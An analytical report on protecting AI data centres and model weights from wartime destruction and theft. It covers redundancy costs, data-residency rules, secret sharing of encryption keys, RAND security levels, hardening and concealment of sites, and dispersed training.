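Using one region is usually sensible in peacetime. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centre failures, examined 116 cloud regions and found that 29 had no problems. Average availability was high whether or not an application used several zones or regions. The institute concluded that spreading an application out is "often not worth the cost and complexity". This is good advice for ordinary outages, but the data include hardly any attacks, so they can't show how useful a distant copy would be in a war. Average availability also doesn't measure the harm from losing data permanently.

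The price depends on what the customer wants to protect. If a provider charges 2 cents per gigabyte to send data to another region, copying a 14-terabyte checkpoint costs $280. Hourly copies would cost about $6,700 a day, or 0.13 per cent of the $5 million a day spent on the training run in the earlier example. Keeping a whole application ready in two regions is far more expensive, because the customer needs a second set of servers and engineers to keep the two in sync.

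Distance also slows databases down. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in a glass fibre, so a signal needs at least 1 millisecond to reach a zone 100 kilometres away and return, and at least 50 milliseconds for a region 5,000 kilometres away. If every change has to wait for confirmation from the other site, a database can make at most 1,000 successive changes per second with the nearby site and 20 with the distant one. It can avoid the delay by sending changes to the distant site afterwards, but it then risks losing the last few seconds of changes. A bank may not accept that risk for payments, but it hardly matters for a checkpoint copied once an hour.

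Many customers never make a deliberate choice about redundancy. A virtual machine and its disk normally sit in one zone. So does some storage, such as the fast class described in AWS's *S3 Express One Zone Availability Zones and Regions*. Customers are responsible for their own remote backups, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes, but someone who sees that Amazon stores a file in three zones may reasonably think that a remote backup already exists.

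### Data-residency rules

Some customers need permission to keep a copy abroad. Data-residency rules require companies to keep certain data within a country, or restrict when they may send it out. According to the legal publisher Chambers, a bank in the UAE may share confidential customer data abroad only with the central bank's approval and the customer's prior written consent. The bank's customer must also acknowledge that foreign legal proceedings could expose the data. AWS advises banks to consult the central bank before they move important activities or confidential data offshore.

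These rules protect customers from foreign courts and preserve the regulator's access, but in a small country they can keep every copy within reach of the same attacker. A second provider inside the UAE would help a bank if one company's systems failed, but much less in a war that covers the country.

After the strikes, the UAE's central bank issued short-term certificates that let banks move some data to foreign data centres, as Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported on 10 March. Semafor found no similar move elsewhere in the Gulf at that time. Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities* also describes the permission as temporary. Bank executives told Unlock Blockchain that banks could apply, case by case, to keep disaster-recovery systems abroad, but that the central bank had not permanently changed its policy.

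Permission granted after an attack helps only with data the bank can still reach. A regulator could avoid this problem by approving an emergency copy in advance, with conditions on who may open it and when.

Policy has not clearly moved in that direction. Varghese's *UAE Central Bank launches world’s first sovereign financial cloud platform* describes a centralised, fully isolated cloud that the central bank is developing with the Emirati company Core42. The cloud could run from several distant sites, but sharing one platform may give many banks a common point of failure. Gulf Times' *Data residency rules reshape payment technology in Qatar and the Gulf* (2026) reported at the end of October that data rules across the Gulf were getting tighter.

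Under such rules, an AI company may be able to copy its own weights abroad but not its users' records. It could then restart its model in another country, but without the documents and history that customers expect.

### Moving data and moving computing

Failover means switching to a substitute when the original fails. Data needs only an up-to-date copy for this, but computing also needs free machines. When several data centres fail, the rest can have too little capacity for the work, as Fortune reported. This shortage was one reason Amazon limited the launch of new virtual machines in the UAE.

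If n equal sites share the work and the owner wants to survive the loss of f of them, the remaining n − f must be able to do all of it. The total capacity required is:

capacity = normal workload × n ÷ (n − f)

With three sites, the owner needs 1.5 times the normal capacity to survive the loss of one and 3 times to survive the loss of two. For work that needs $30 billion worth of data centres, that means spending $45 billion or $90 billion.

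For most companies, a copy of the data is an excellent investment but a complete idle duplicate of the site is a poor one, because a spare accelerator costs as much to buy as one in use. The owner of the $30 billion site in the earlier example writes it off at $6 billion a year, and losing it would interrupt $9 billion of output. An idle duplicate would also cost about $6 billion a year. If the original has a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, the duplicate would prevent an average of only $180 million of interruption a year. It would pay for itself only if the interruption cost more than 30 times as much, as it might for a service on which lives depend.

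Filling the spare machines with work that can stop is cheaper than leaving them idle. Suppose a laboratory has two equal sites and uses half of each for inference and half for research. If it loses one, it can stop the research at the other and still serve all its users, provided the weights and user data are already there. This arrangement delays research only after an attack.

A company can also rent capacity from a provider that shares one reserve of machines among many customers. This works for accidents because they rarely affect all the customers at once, but a war can make every customer in a region need replacement machines on the same day. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers found capacity elsewhere, probably because ordinary servers are plentiful and the two regions are small compared with Amazon's worldwide network. Accelerators are much scarcer, so an AI company should not count on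 finding thousands of free ones without a contract that reserves them.

Inference and training also differ in what they can move.

| | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What the other site needs | Weights, software, user data | Full checkpoint, software, training data |
| With fewer accelerators | Serves fewer users or gives shorter answers | Runs more slowly, if the model still fits in memory |
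| How the work can move | In small parts, to several sites | Usually as one job, to one large cluster |
| What an interruption costs | Revenue and customers, immediately | Delay, plus work since the last remote checkpoint |

Inference is easier to move than training because each request needs only enough accelerators to run one copy of the model, and requests from different users don't depend on each other. An owner can therefore split users among several sites. If those sites have too few machines, smaller models can take over some of the work. A large training run may get little use from the same number of chips if they are scattered over ten sites.

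If accelerators are in short supply, training will usually have to wait, possibly for a long time. Suppose an attack destroys the only large cluster on day 60 of a 100-day run. Hourly copies sent over a fast connection limit the lost work to 79 minutes, but 40 days of training remain. A substitute cluster running at a quarter of the speed would take 160 days to finish, so the model would be about four months late. If the owner has no substitute, training stops until someone rebuilds the site or the owner buys time on another cluster.

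## How extra copies protect against loss and invite theft

Each extra copy of a model's weights lowers the risk of losing the model but raises the risk of theft. A copy in a distant country, for example, can survive a war at home, but it also gives thieves one more site to break into.

### Loss and theft in numbers

Suppose an owner keeps n full copies at n sites. In a given year, each site has a probability p of losing its copy for good and a probability q of letting a thief take it. If the sites are independent of each other:

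chance of losing every copy = pⁿ

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the second formula, 1 − q is the chance that thieves fail at one site and (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that they fail at all n sites, so 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that they succeed at least once. If p and q are both 1 per cent, going from one copy to five cuts the risk of total loss from 1 per cent to 1 in 10 billion, but raises the risk of theft from 1 per cent to about 4.9 per cent.

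Most of the protection that extra copies give against loss comes from the second copy. Suppose each copy has an independent chance p of being lost and q of being stolen. Let L be the cost of losing the last copy and S the cost of a theft. A second copy lowers the expected cost of loss by L × p(1 − p) and raises the expected cost of theft by S × q(1 − q). When p equals q, a second copy is worth having if L is greater than S. A third copy lowers the expected cost of loss by only L × p²(1 − p), so when p and q are both 1 per cent, it is worth having only if L is more than 99 times S. For an open model, S is close to zero, so the owner can keep as many copies as it likes. For a secret model with dangerous capabilities, S may be greater than L, and even a second full copy may be a mistake.

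Both risks are correlated across sites. The strikes in the Gulf showed that nearby copies can be lost together, so the second copy should be far from the first. Thefts can also have a common cause. If one administrator's password opens all five sites, a thief who gets it can steal from any of them, so the fifth copy adds little to the risk of theft.

A single poorly guarded copy can add more risk of theft than several well-guarded ones. If a researcher also keeps the weights on a laptop that has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen, the total risk for the five sites and the laptop is 14.4 per cent. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, laboratories sometimes still store weights on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expects this to become rarer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs,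 to SL5, which should stop the most determined operations of the strongest states. From SL2 upwards, it allows weights to be stored only on servers.

### Shamir's scheme

Secret sharing reduces the risk of both loss and theft. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes how to divide data into n pieces so that any k pieces can rebuild it, but k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. The three people receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first and third person together can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4 and its height at x = 0 is 11 − 4 = 7. The first person alone knows only one point, and a line through that point can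 have any height at x = 0.

Real systems do this with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that every possible secret remains equally likely to someone who holds too few shares. To require three people, the owner replaces the line with a curve that has two random coefficients, usually a parabola.

Shamir's method resembles the erasure coding described earlier, but only one of the two numbers that define the line is data. The other, the slope, is random, which hides the secret but makes every share as large as the secret.

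If any three of five shares are enough to recover the secret, a thief has to steal at least three. There are ten ways to choose three shares out of five, so the probability of a successful theft is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The owner loses the secret only if at least three shares disappear, which has the same probability. The table compares this with other arrangements, again with p and q at 1 per cent.

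| Arrangement | Chance of total loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 1% | 1% |
| Two full copies | 0.01% | 2% |
| Five full copies | 0.00000001% | 4.9% |
| Any 2 of 3 shares | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any 3 of 5 shares | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| All 5 of 5 shares | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |

The scheme also works when destruction and theft happen together. If recovering the secret takes any three of five shares, an attack can destroy two and a thief can read two of the remaining three. The owner can still recover the secret, but the thief can't.

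An owner can choose k, the number of shares needed to recover the data, to suit the danger. Suppose war raises each site's yearly chance of destruction to 20 per cent, while its chance of theft stays at 1 per cent. If recovery takes 3 of 5 shares, the risk of total loss is 5.8 per cent. If it takes 2 of 5, that risk falls to 0.7 per cent, and the risk of theft rises only to 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that the shares are separate. If one administrator controls the servers holding all five, the data is no safer from that administrator than a single copy would be.

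### Sharing the key instead of the weights

Five shares of a 2-terabyte model take up 10 terabytes, and a site has to fetch three of them to rebuild the model. This much storage and transfer is manageable for a finished model but awkward for a training run that sends out a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour.

The practical solution is to encrypt the weights and split only the key into shares. A typical key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and each share is the same size. The owner can then store encrypted copies of the weights at many sites. Anyone who steals a copy gets a file that looks like random numbers and is useless without the key.

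Encryption creates a new danger, because losing the key makes every copy unreadable at once. If the only key is kept in one place and has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, five encrypted copies at five sites have a 1 per cent chance of all becoming unreadable that year, which is the same as the chance of losing a single unencrypted copy. Splitting the key into five shares, any three of which are enough, reduces that to about 1 in 100,000. The key is still the weakest point, so a sixth encrypted copy would add almost no protection.

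At SL5, RAND calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", which forbids any alternative way to retrieve a key, so losing the key means losing the data. The policy helps against spies, who could abuse an emergency recovery procedure. But if the key exists in only one place, a bomb could destroy it and make the data unrecoverable. Splitting the key into shares arguably satisfies the policy, as long as combining them is the only normal way to obtain the key and nobody keeps a spare.

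Key holders should work in different buildings, preferably in different countries. If all five attend the same meeting, one attack could kill enough of them to make the model unrecoverable. Holders also change jobs, forget passwords and lose devices, so a restore drill should include rebuilding the key from its shares.

The owner can renew the shares without changing the secret by adding a second line that passes through zero. Adding y = 5x to the example line y = 7 + 4x gives y = 7 + 9x, so the three shares become 16, 25 and 34, and the secret is still 7. A thief who stole the old first share, 11, and later steals the new second share, 25, would calculate the secret as −3. If the holders erase their old shares, monthly renewal forces a thief to collect enough shares within one month.

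### A running model has to be decrypted

Encryption protects a backup well because the backup can stay encrypted until someone needs to restore it. But chips can't compute with encrypted weights at any useful speed, so every site that serves a model must hold the decrypted weights in its chips' memory. If ten sites serve the model and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6 per cent a year, however well the owner guards the backups.

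**Confidential computing** reduces the exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware. Before the chip receives the decryption key, it computes a hash of the program it is about to run and signs the hash with a secret built in at the factory. The key server releases the key only after checking that the signature comes from a genuine chip and the hash belongs to an approved program. Site administrators can move the encrypted weights but can't read them. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic describe how to apply this to AI, with separate protection for users' data and for the model. Irregular presents the paper as a fuller version of RAND's short instructions.

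RAND wants the protected hardware to run only audited, signed code and output only the model's answers. It also wants protection against physical attacks, which GPUs lacked in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, found that the gap remained. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand. Confidential computing is therefore useful against a hacker or a dishonest administrator, but it may do much less against soldiers who capture a site and take the machines.

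**Limits on outgoing data** slow theft because the weights are so large. At SL4, RAND suggests that hardware should limit all data leaving a protected system each year to, for example, 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, so a full copy would take 20 years. However, RAND advises owners to assume that a thief needs much less than the full file. A version with only 4 bits per weight works reasonably well, and a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. If a tenth of the file is enough, the theft would take two years. The weights would by then have lost about 94 per cent of their value, given the six-month half-life assumed earlier.

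The same limit would be too low for a public service. A hundred gigabytes a year is about 3 kilobytes, or roughly 500 words, per second. If a model writes a thousand words in ten seconds, it could serve only about five users at a time. RAND allows the protected system to be a single machine instead of a whole data centre, so a company could serve more people by adding machines, each with its own allowance. But 20 machines could each leak a different 5 per cent of the weights, and an intruder who controlled all of them would have the whole model in a year. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work. Both may be right, since a strict limit suits a research cluster with a few dozen users far better than a popular chatbot.

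Output limits also conflict with remote backups, because a device that measures traffic can't distinguish an encrypted checkpoint from stolen weights. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network that handles the weights, to one building. Data above the limit would have to leave on encrypted drives. For the training run that costs $5 million a day, a daily courier who takes 12 hours would put up to 36 hours of work at risk, worth $7.5 million. Hourly copies over a fast connection would reduce that to $270,000. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can be made safe, because they doubt that even several encryption devices in a row would stop the strongest states.

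**Keeping the full weights at fewer sites** lowers the risk of theft. Serving the model from three sites instead of ten cuts the yearly chance of theft from 9.6 to 3 per cent. But each of the three is a bigger target, and losing one removes a third of the capacity. By the formula in the previous section, an owner who wants to keep $30 billion worth of capacity after losing a site needs $33.3 billion of data centres with ten sites, or $45 billion with three. Spread over five years, the extra $11.7 billion costs about $2.3 billion a year, which is worth paying only if a theft would do at least about $35 billion of damage.

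That is far more than a stolen commercial model is worth to a thief, but a dangerous model could do that much harm to other people. A cheaper compromise is to keep all ten sites, run the most sensitive model at three of them and use the others for older or smaller models. If one of the three is destroyed, the owner can decide whether the emergency justifies sending the sensitive model's weights to a fourth site.

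Limiting who may copy the weights keeps the number of sites holding them from growing unnoticed. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

### Erasing a copy when an intruder arrives

An owner with backups elsewhere can let a threatened site erase its own weights, losing only some time and whatever the site hasn't yet sent out. If the site holds the only copy, erasing it causes the same loss as an attack that destroys the weights.

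Overwriting a 2-terabyte model at 5 gigabytes per second takes nearly seven minutes. If the stored weights are encrypted, the site can make them unreadable almost instantly by deleting the 32-byte key. It must also clear the decrypted weights from its chips, since Guo and Tomlinson warn that memory can keep remnants of sensitive data after a task ends. Erasing the weights doesn't help once a thief has copied them elsewhere. Copying the model over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes, so a site that doesn't limit outgoing data must notice the theft before then.

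Hardware security modules, which are sealed devices for storing keys, already work on this principle, and many erase their contents when someone opens the case. RAND proposes a version that would hold a whole model and run it inside a tamperproof enclosure. In 2024 it knew of no existing one. (It asks for "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, apparently by mistake, since that standard has only four levels.)

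False alarms are the main danger. Suppose a site has a 1 per cent chance per year of an intrusion that would end in theft, and the alarm that triggers erasure detects 90 per cent of these intrusions in time. If the alarm also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of going off for no reason, or about 3.65 per cent a year, about four out of five erasures would be unnecessary.

Whether automatic erasure is worthwhile depends on having a backup elsewhere. If a theft costs $500 million, erasure prevents an average of $4.5 million of damage a year. With a backup, a false alarm might stop the $30 billion site for six hours, which costs about $4 million each time, or an average of $150,000 a year. Without a backup, a false alarm destroys a model that costs $1 billion to replace, and the average cost rises to $36 million a year, eight times the damage that erasure prevents.

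Even with backups, a single fault, such as a bad software update sent to all sites, could trigger the alarm everywhere. If one false alarm in a hundred went off at every site, the yearly chance of losing every copy would be about 1 in 2,700, nearly 40 times the risk with 3 of 5 shares. At least one backup should therefore be offline and outside the alarm system's control.

An attacker who wants to stop the model from running could also trigger the alarm on purpose, so a cautious owner can respond in stages. The site first cuts its outgoing connections, then deletes its copy of the key, and erases the encrypted files only after people have confirmed the intrusion. Deleting the key locally is reversible because the holders of the shares can issue it again. They should first check that the intruder has gone, so that they don't give the thief the key.

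### What the security levels require

RAND based its five security levels on interviews with 32 experts and a list of about 38 ways to attack model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud data centres with guards |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Only authorised people, with a log of visitors |
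| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines, and frequent searches |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | No one person or pair can enter without further approval, and nobody may bring digital devices |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Several armed guards, nobody works alone, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week |

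These measures would make a site much harder to enter but no harder to hit from the air. RAND's report covers only the theft and copying of weights, not availability. At SL5 it explicitly ranks security above availability, so staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical failure. An owner could meet SL5 with a single copy of the model and lose it in a fire. *Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026) uses a method from safety engineering to plan the defence of an AI data centre. The method starts from the losses an owner wants to prevent, which can include both the destruction and the theft of a model.

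The 2024 levels also leave out training data, program code and research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five similar levels for ideas. An owner can't lock ideas away like a single file, because someone can pass them on in a short conversation.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable for the time being. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, which would mean withstanding an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft requires entrances that stop anyone from slipping in behind another person, shielded racks for the most sensitive systems, and at least two people in protected areas.

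Unlike RAND's levels, the draft names availability as a goal, but it gives little guidance on how to achieve it. It adds measures to ten families of NIST's general catalogue of security controls, but not to contingency planning, the family for backups and alternative sites. Thiergart and colleagues say that most controls from existing high-security standards still apply, so an owner would have to look in those standards for guidance on backups and alternative sites. They chose to begin with measures that take years to prepare, and a second site is arguably one of these.

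RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres has a narrower purpose. These sites would only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. They would use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says owners can build such a site with proven technology, which is more optimistic than its view of SL5 two years earlier. Much of the difference is probably because the design leaves out training and most everyday uses.

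The design's stated aims, confidentiality and integrity, do not include surviving destruction. This is a serious omission because RAND recommends these sites for national security and emergency response, where people may need the model most during an attack. A second site would be worth the added risk of theft. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of theft and a 1 per cent chance of destruction per year, adding the second raises the risk of theft to 0.2 per cent but cuts the risk of losing every copy from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, provided the sites are far apart.

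NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, contains recommendations rather than requirements, and public comment closed on 25 September 2026. It sets no rules for physical access, which NIST leaves to a separate project. For the computing environment, it recommends confidential computing, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval of critical actions. Human approval would suit decisions to copy or erase model weights.

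The draft treats resilience as recovery from broken parts. It recommends spare hardware, checkpoints and having the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a training step. None of these measures helps if the whole site is lost. Guo and Tomlinson say that training across several data centres improves fault tolerance, but they also list such training among the threats.

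## Hardening, hiding and dispersing computing capacity

An owner can protect a file by copying it, but accelerators, transformers and buildings must themselves survive an attack. Hardening makes a site harder to damage, hiding makes it harder to find, and dispersal spreads capacity over sites far apart so that one strike can't destroy all of it.

### Walls, filters and concrete

Most data centres are well protected against intruders but have little protection against air attack. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, admitted in November 2026 that the country's data centres lack heavy concrete and are fairly easy to damage, according to the Russian news service NSN.

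**Perimeter security** is the usual starting point. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes a security consultant who lists fences, vehicle barriers, cameras, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. These measures keep a car bomb at a distance, where its blast does much less harm. They don't stop a drone that flies over the fence or an employee with a valid pass.

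**Screens and sensors** give some protection against threats from above. Peter Judge of Uptime Institute, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says operators can build protective screens around generators and ventilation units and hang nets that obstruct reconnaissance from the air. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn staff to take shelter. Radio sensors alone aren't enough, because some new drones send no radio signals. The law usually forbids operators to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission.

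**Filtered cooling air** protects servers from the smoke of a nearby fire. A site that cools its racks with outdoor air can fit finer filters and shutters, but it can't keep the shutters closed for long without turning off the servers. A hall with 10 megawatts of servers and 20,000 cubic metres of air would warm by 20 degrees in about 50 seconds if the machines and walls absorbed none of the heat.

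Sealed liquid cooling avoids this problem because no outside air reaches the chips, although the chillers still stand outdoors. Sealed cooling may also need more electricity. Yandex Cloud (2026) reports that one of its air-cooled sites draws only 10 per cent more power than its computers use, and the company's figures imply a world average of about 50 per cent more.

**Underground halls** offer the strongest protection against blast. Larry Hall, whose company Survival Condo sells bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as a building above ground. A 100,000-square-foot bunker would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Converting an old bunker can be cheaper. The least expensive conversion the company has priced was $45 million for 54,000 square feet, or about $830 per square foot.

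The consultancy iKS-Consulting estimates a lower premium for building underground in Russia, of 30 to 40 per cent, according to Digi24's *Măsuri disperate în Rusia*. It estimates that a modern data centre costs 1.2 to 1.3 billion roubles per megawatt, so putting a 10-megawatt site underground would add 3.6 to 5.2 billion roubles. The extra money pays for supports, waterproofing, ventilation shafts, escape routes, equipment hoists and cables from the surface.

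The two estimates may measure different things. Hall prices the bare structure, while iKS-Consulting compares whole facilities of equal capacity. If the structure makes up about a third of a facility's cost, doubling the structure's cost raises the total by about a third.

Whether burying a data centre is worth the money depends on the risk of attack. Suppose a one-gigawatt site has 3 million square feet of floor, so burying it would add $3 billion to its $30 billion cost. Losing such a site with no substitute would cost $39 billion, as calculated earlier. Over five years, burial pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of destruction by at least 1.5 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible in Abu Dhabi but not in Texas.

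The calculation leaves out construction time. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for one above ground, and accelerators lose much of their value in an extra year.

An independent expert told CNews that he expects only five to ten underground data centres in Russia by 2031, each of 5 to 10 megawatts. Together they would meet 1 to 3 per cent of the country's demand. The telecoms company Rostelecom is negotiating to build one with the mining company Nornickel, which has its own power stations and gas fields.

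Building deep underground stops drones and, according to the same expert, some missiles. It doesn't protect parts that must reach the surface, such as power lines, fibre, air shafts and chillers, or stop people from entering through the door. The Russian technology site ServerNews mentions a data centre that criminals ran in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach, Germany. German police raided it in 2019.

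The governor of Russia's Kemerovo region has proposed a cheaper option, placing data centres in worked-out coal pits about 300 metres deep. The sides of a pit would shield a building from blasts at ground level, but the building would also need a strong roof because the pit is open to the sky.

### Air defence and the price of an interceptor

Air defences are meant to stop a weapon before it arrives, often with a missile that costs far more than the weapon. Public estimates put the cost of an Iranian Shahed drone at roughly $20,000 to $50,000 and that of an American Patriot interceptor at about $4 million. At $40,000 per drone, one interceptor costs as much as 100 drones.

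Firing an expensive interceptor missile can still be sensible, because the defender should compare its price with the damage it prevents. If an interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a drone that would do $100 million of damage, it saves $80 million on average. Supply is the more serious problem. Factories make these missiles slowly, and the same stock has to protect cities, air bases and refineries, so data centres may not get priority.

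Cheaper interceptors would help. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes a San Francisco start-up that plans to protect data centres, airports and power grids with autonomous interceptor drones. The company's announcement does not show that the drones work.

Protecting a Russian data centre against drones costs hundreds of millions of roubles or more, but that may still be much less than the cost of burying even a 10-megawatt one. An owner may therefore choose air defence first, although it does not protect the site once a weapon gets through, or against hackers, thieves or insiders.

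### What gives a site away

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much power. A one-gigawatt site requires high-voltage lines or its own power station, and rows of chillers to release the heat. A buried site still has to release its heat, and the digging is visible from above.

Permit applications, grid connection plans and owners' advertising to customers, investors and future staff reveal as much about a data centre as photographs do. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses publicly available satellite images and permits to estimate the size of the sites it tracks, and an intelligence agency can certainly do the same.

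Yandex did little to hide its sites before October 2026. It described Sasovo as its largest data centre, and in 2022 the regional governor spoke of tens of thousands of servers there. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* describes how two groups that analyse public information quickly identified the site after drones struck it.

The site also stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that has been under British sanctions since 2024 for its role in Russia's defence industry. At first, outsiders could not tell whether the attackers were targeting the data centre, the factory or both. Hiding a building's purpose does little to protect it if the building next door is already a target.

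In March 2026 Yandex Cloud had also published the capacity of a new zone, 40 megawatts and 2,800 racks, and said data reached an older zone nearby in less than a millisecond. UA.News' *Drones attacked Yandex's third data center in Russia* gives 2,880 racks for the Vladimir data centre that drones hit in October, so the new zone was probably there. The short distance between the zones made the new one convenient for databases but exposed both to the same attack.

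After Ukrainian drone strikes, Russia's digital ministry recommended making existing data centres less visible from the air, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. Camouflage may make it harder to see which part of a site matters most or how badly an attack has damaged it, but it can't remove a building from older satellite images.

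### Yandex's undisclosed zone

Yandex has since become more secretive. It launched a new site on 23 October, according to *Yandex Cloud запустил новую площадку и восстановил доступ к 90,47% данных* (2026). In November it announced a new availability zone, ru-central1-f, which may be the same site. Tom's Hardware noted that Yandex gave no geographic details.

Yandex says it has moved three supercomputers. Life.ru's *«Яндекс» вернул доступ к 97,16% данных в «облаке» после атак на дата-центры* reports that each will stand at a different site and that Yandex won't say where.

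Yandex opened the new site 15 days after the first strike. A new building takes about a year and a half, so the company must have used one that already existed or was nearly finished. Its power lines and chillers were probably visible long before the site opened, so the only secret is whose servers are inside.

Secrecy of this kind suits small machines. Yandex's best supercomputer draws 583 kilowatts, so it could share a building with other companies' servers without attracting attention, but a campus drawing a gigawatt, about 1,700 times as much, could not. If Yandex's account is right, it could also move its supercomputers within three weeks, whereas the owner of a large campus cannot hide it again once someone publishes the address.

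It is too early to say whether the location will stay secret. The landlord, the grid company, the hauliers and the engineers all have to know something about it. Even a long period without a strike would be weak evidence of secrecy, because an attacker might know the address and prefer other targets.

Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to judge their risk of losing data. Yandex Cloud promises to notify them when zones are added or change location, and says that using several zones greatly reduces this risk. But customers who don't know where a zone is can't check whether it lies near another zone or uses the same substation. Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud* reports that the company calls its new locations independent and places them in different regions. A provider could let an outside auditor confirm such a claim without publishing the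 addresses.

A hidden site is still connected to customers and to the company's own network, so hackers can attack it without knowing where it is; insiders already know its location.

### Spreading capacity out

If an owner splits computing capacity equally among ten sites, an attack that destroys one removes a tenth of the capacity. But the owner has to pay for more land, guards, spare parts and network links, and needs unused capacity at the surviving sites to take over the lost site's work.

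Governments often recommend dispersal long before owners complete it. In 2023, after drones hit Moscow, Russia's digital ministry advised other ministries to keep their data in several distant data centres. CNews reported one security executive's estimate that the move could cost up to 10 per cent of a ministry's IT spending. Three years later, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimated that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres were still in and around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones.

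On 2 November 2026 President Putin ordered a reserve of 10 per cent of the space and capacity in data centres that the state doesn't own, according to Vedomosti. If ten equal sites each keep a tenth of their capacity free, they can cover the loss of one site but not two. Yandex may have lost half of its computing power in four nights. The decree also allows temporary use of foreign data centres, although Shadaev said he would rather see Russian data centres go underground than abroad.

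### Why training has favoured one site

Users' requests are easy to divide among sites, but a training run is harder to divide because its chips must combine their results at every step. In the most common arrangement, called data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different examples. At the end of each step, each group has calculated proposed corrections to the weights. The groups average these corrections and apply the result, so all copies stay identical.

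For a model with one trillion parameters, a list of corrections with 2 bytes for each parameter takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it over a link of 1 terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging corrections after every step lengthens it to 26 seconds. If the sites exchange corrections only once every 100 steps, the transfer adds 16 seconds to 1,000 seconds of work, or 1.6 per cent.

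The general formula is:

extra time = E ÷ (H × S)

E is the time for one exchange, S is the time for one step, and H is the number of steps between exchanges.

| Exchange | Extra time at 1 terabit per second | Extra time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 160% | 1,600% |
| Every 100 steps | 1.6% | 16% |
| Every 500 steps | 0.32% | 3.2% |

These figures assume that the chips wait during the exchange. A program can avoid much of the delay by computing while the data travel, and less precise numbers make the list smaller. Distance adds only milliseconds to each exchange, so it hardly matters here.

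Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested training with infrequent exchanges between groups of chips in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the groups average their changes and continue from the result. With eight groups, this worked as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. However, their models had at most 400 million parameters, 2,500 times fewer than the model in the example.

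However, the copies drift apart as each adapts to its own examples, and their average may be worse than a model that had all the examples at every step. Longer intervals between exchanges save more communication but increase this risk. Training also still requires large clusters, because the chips within each group exchange results many times in every step. An owner can therefore split a run over four big sites much more easily than over a thousand small ones.

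Dispersing a training run lets it continue after a strike, which is the main benefit for the defender. Suppose four equal sites share a 100-day run, exchange updates every 100 steps, and lose one site on day 60. The other three still have the model as of the last exchange. The run loses at most 17 minutes of the destroyed site's work and continues at three quarters of its original speed, so the remaining 40 days of training take about 53. A run at a single site would have stopped. The drawback is that every site holds a full copy of the model, which a thief could take.

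### The largest runs over several sites

Large companies already train models across sites, but mostly by exchanging data frequently over very fast private links. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company trained the Gemini 2.5 models on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. All the groups stayed synchronised, so they had to exchange data often. The report doesn't give the distance between the sites, so it is hard to judge whether one attack could have reached them all.

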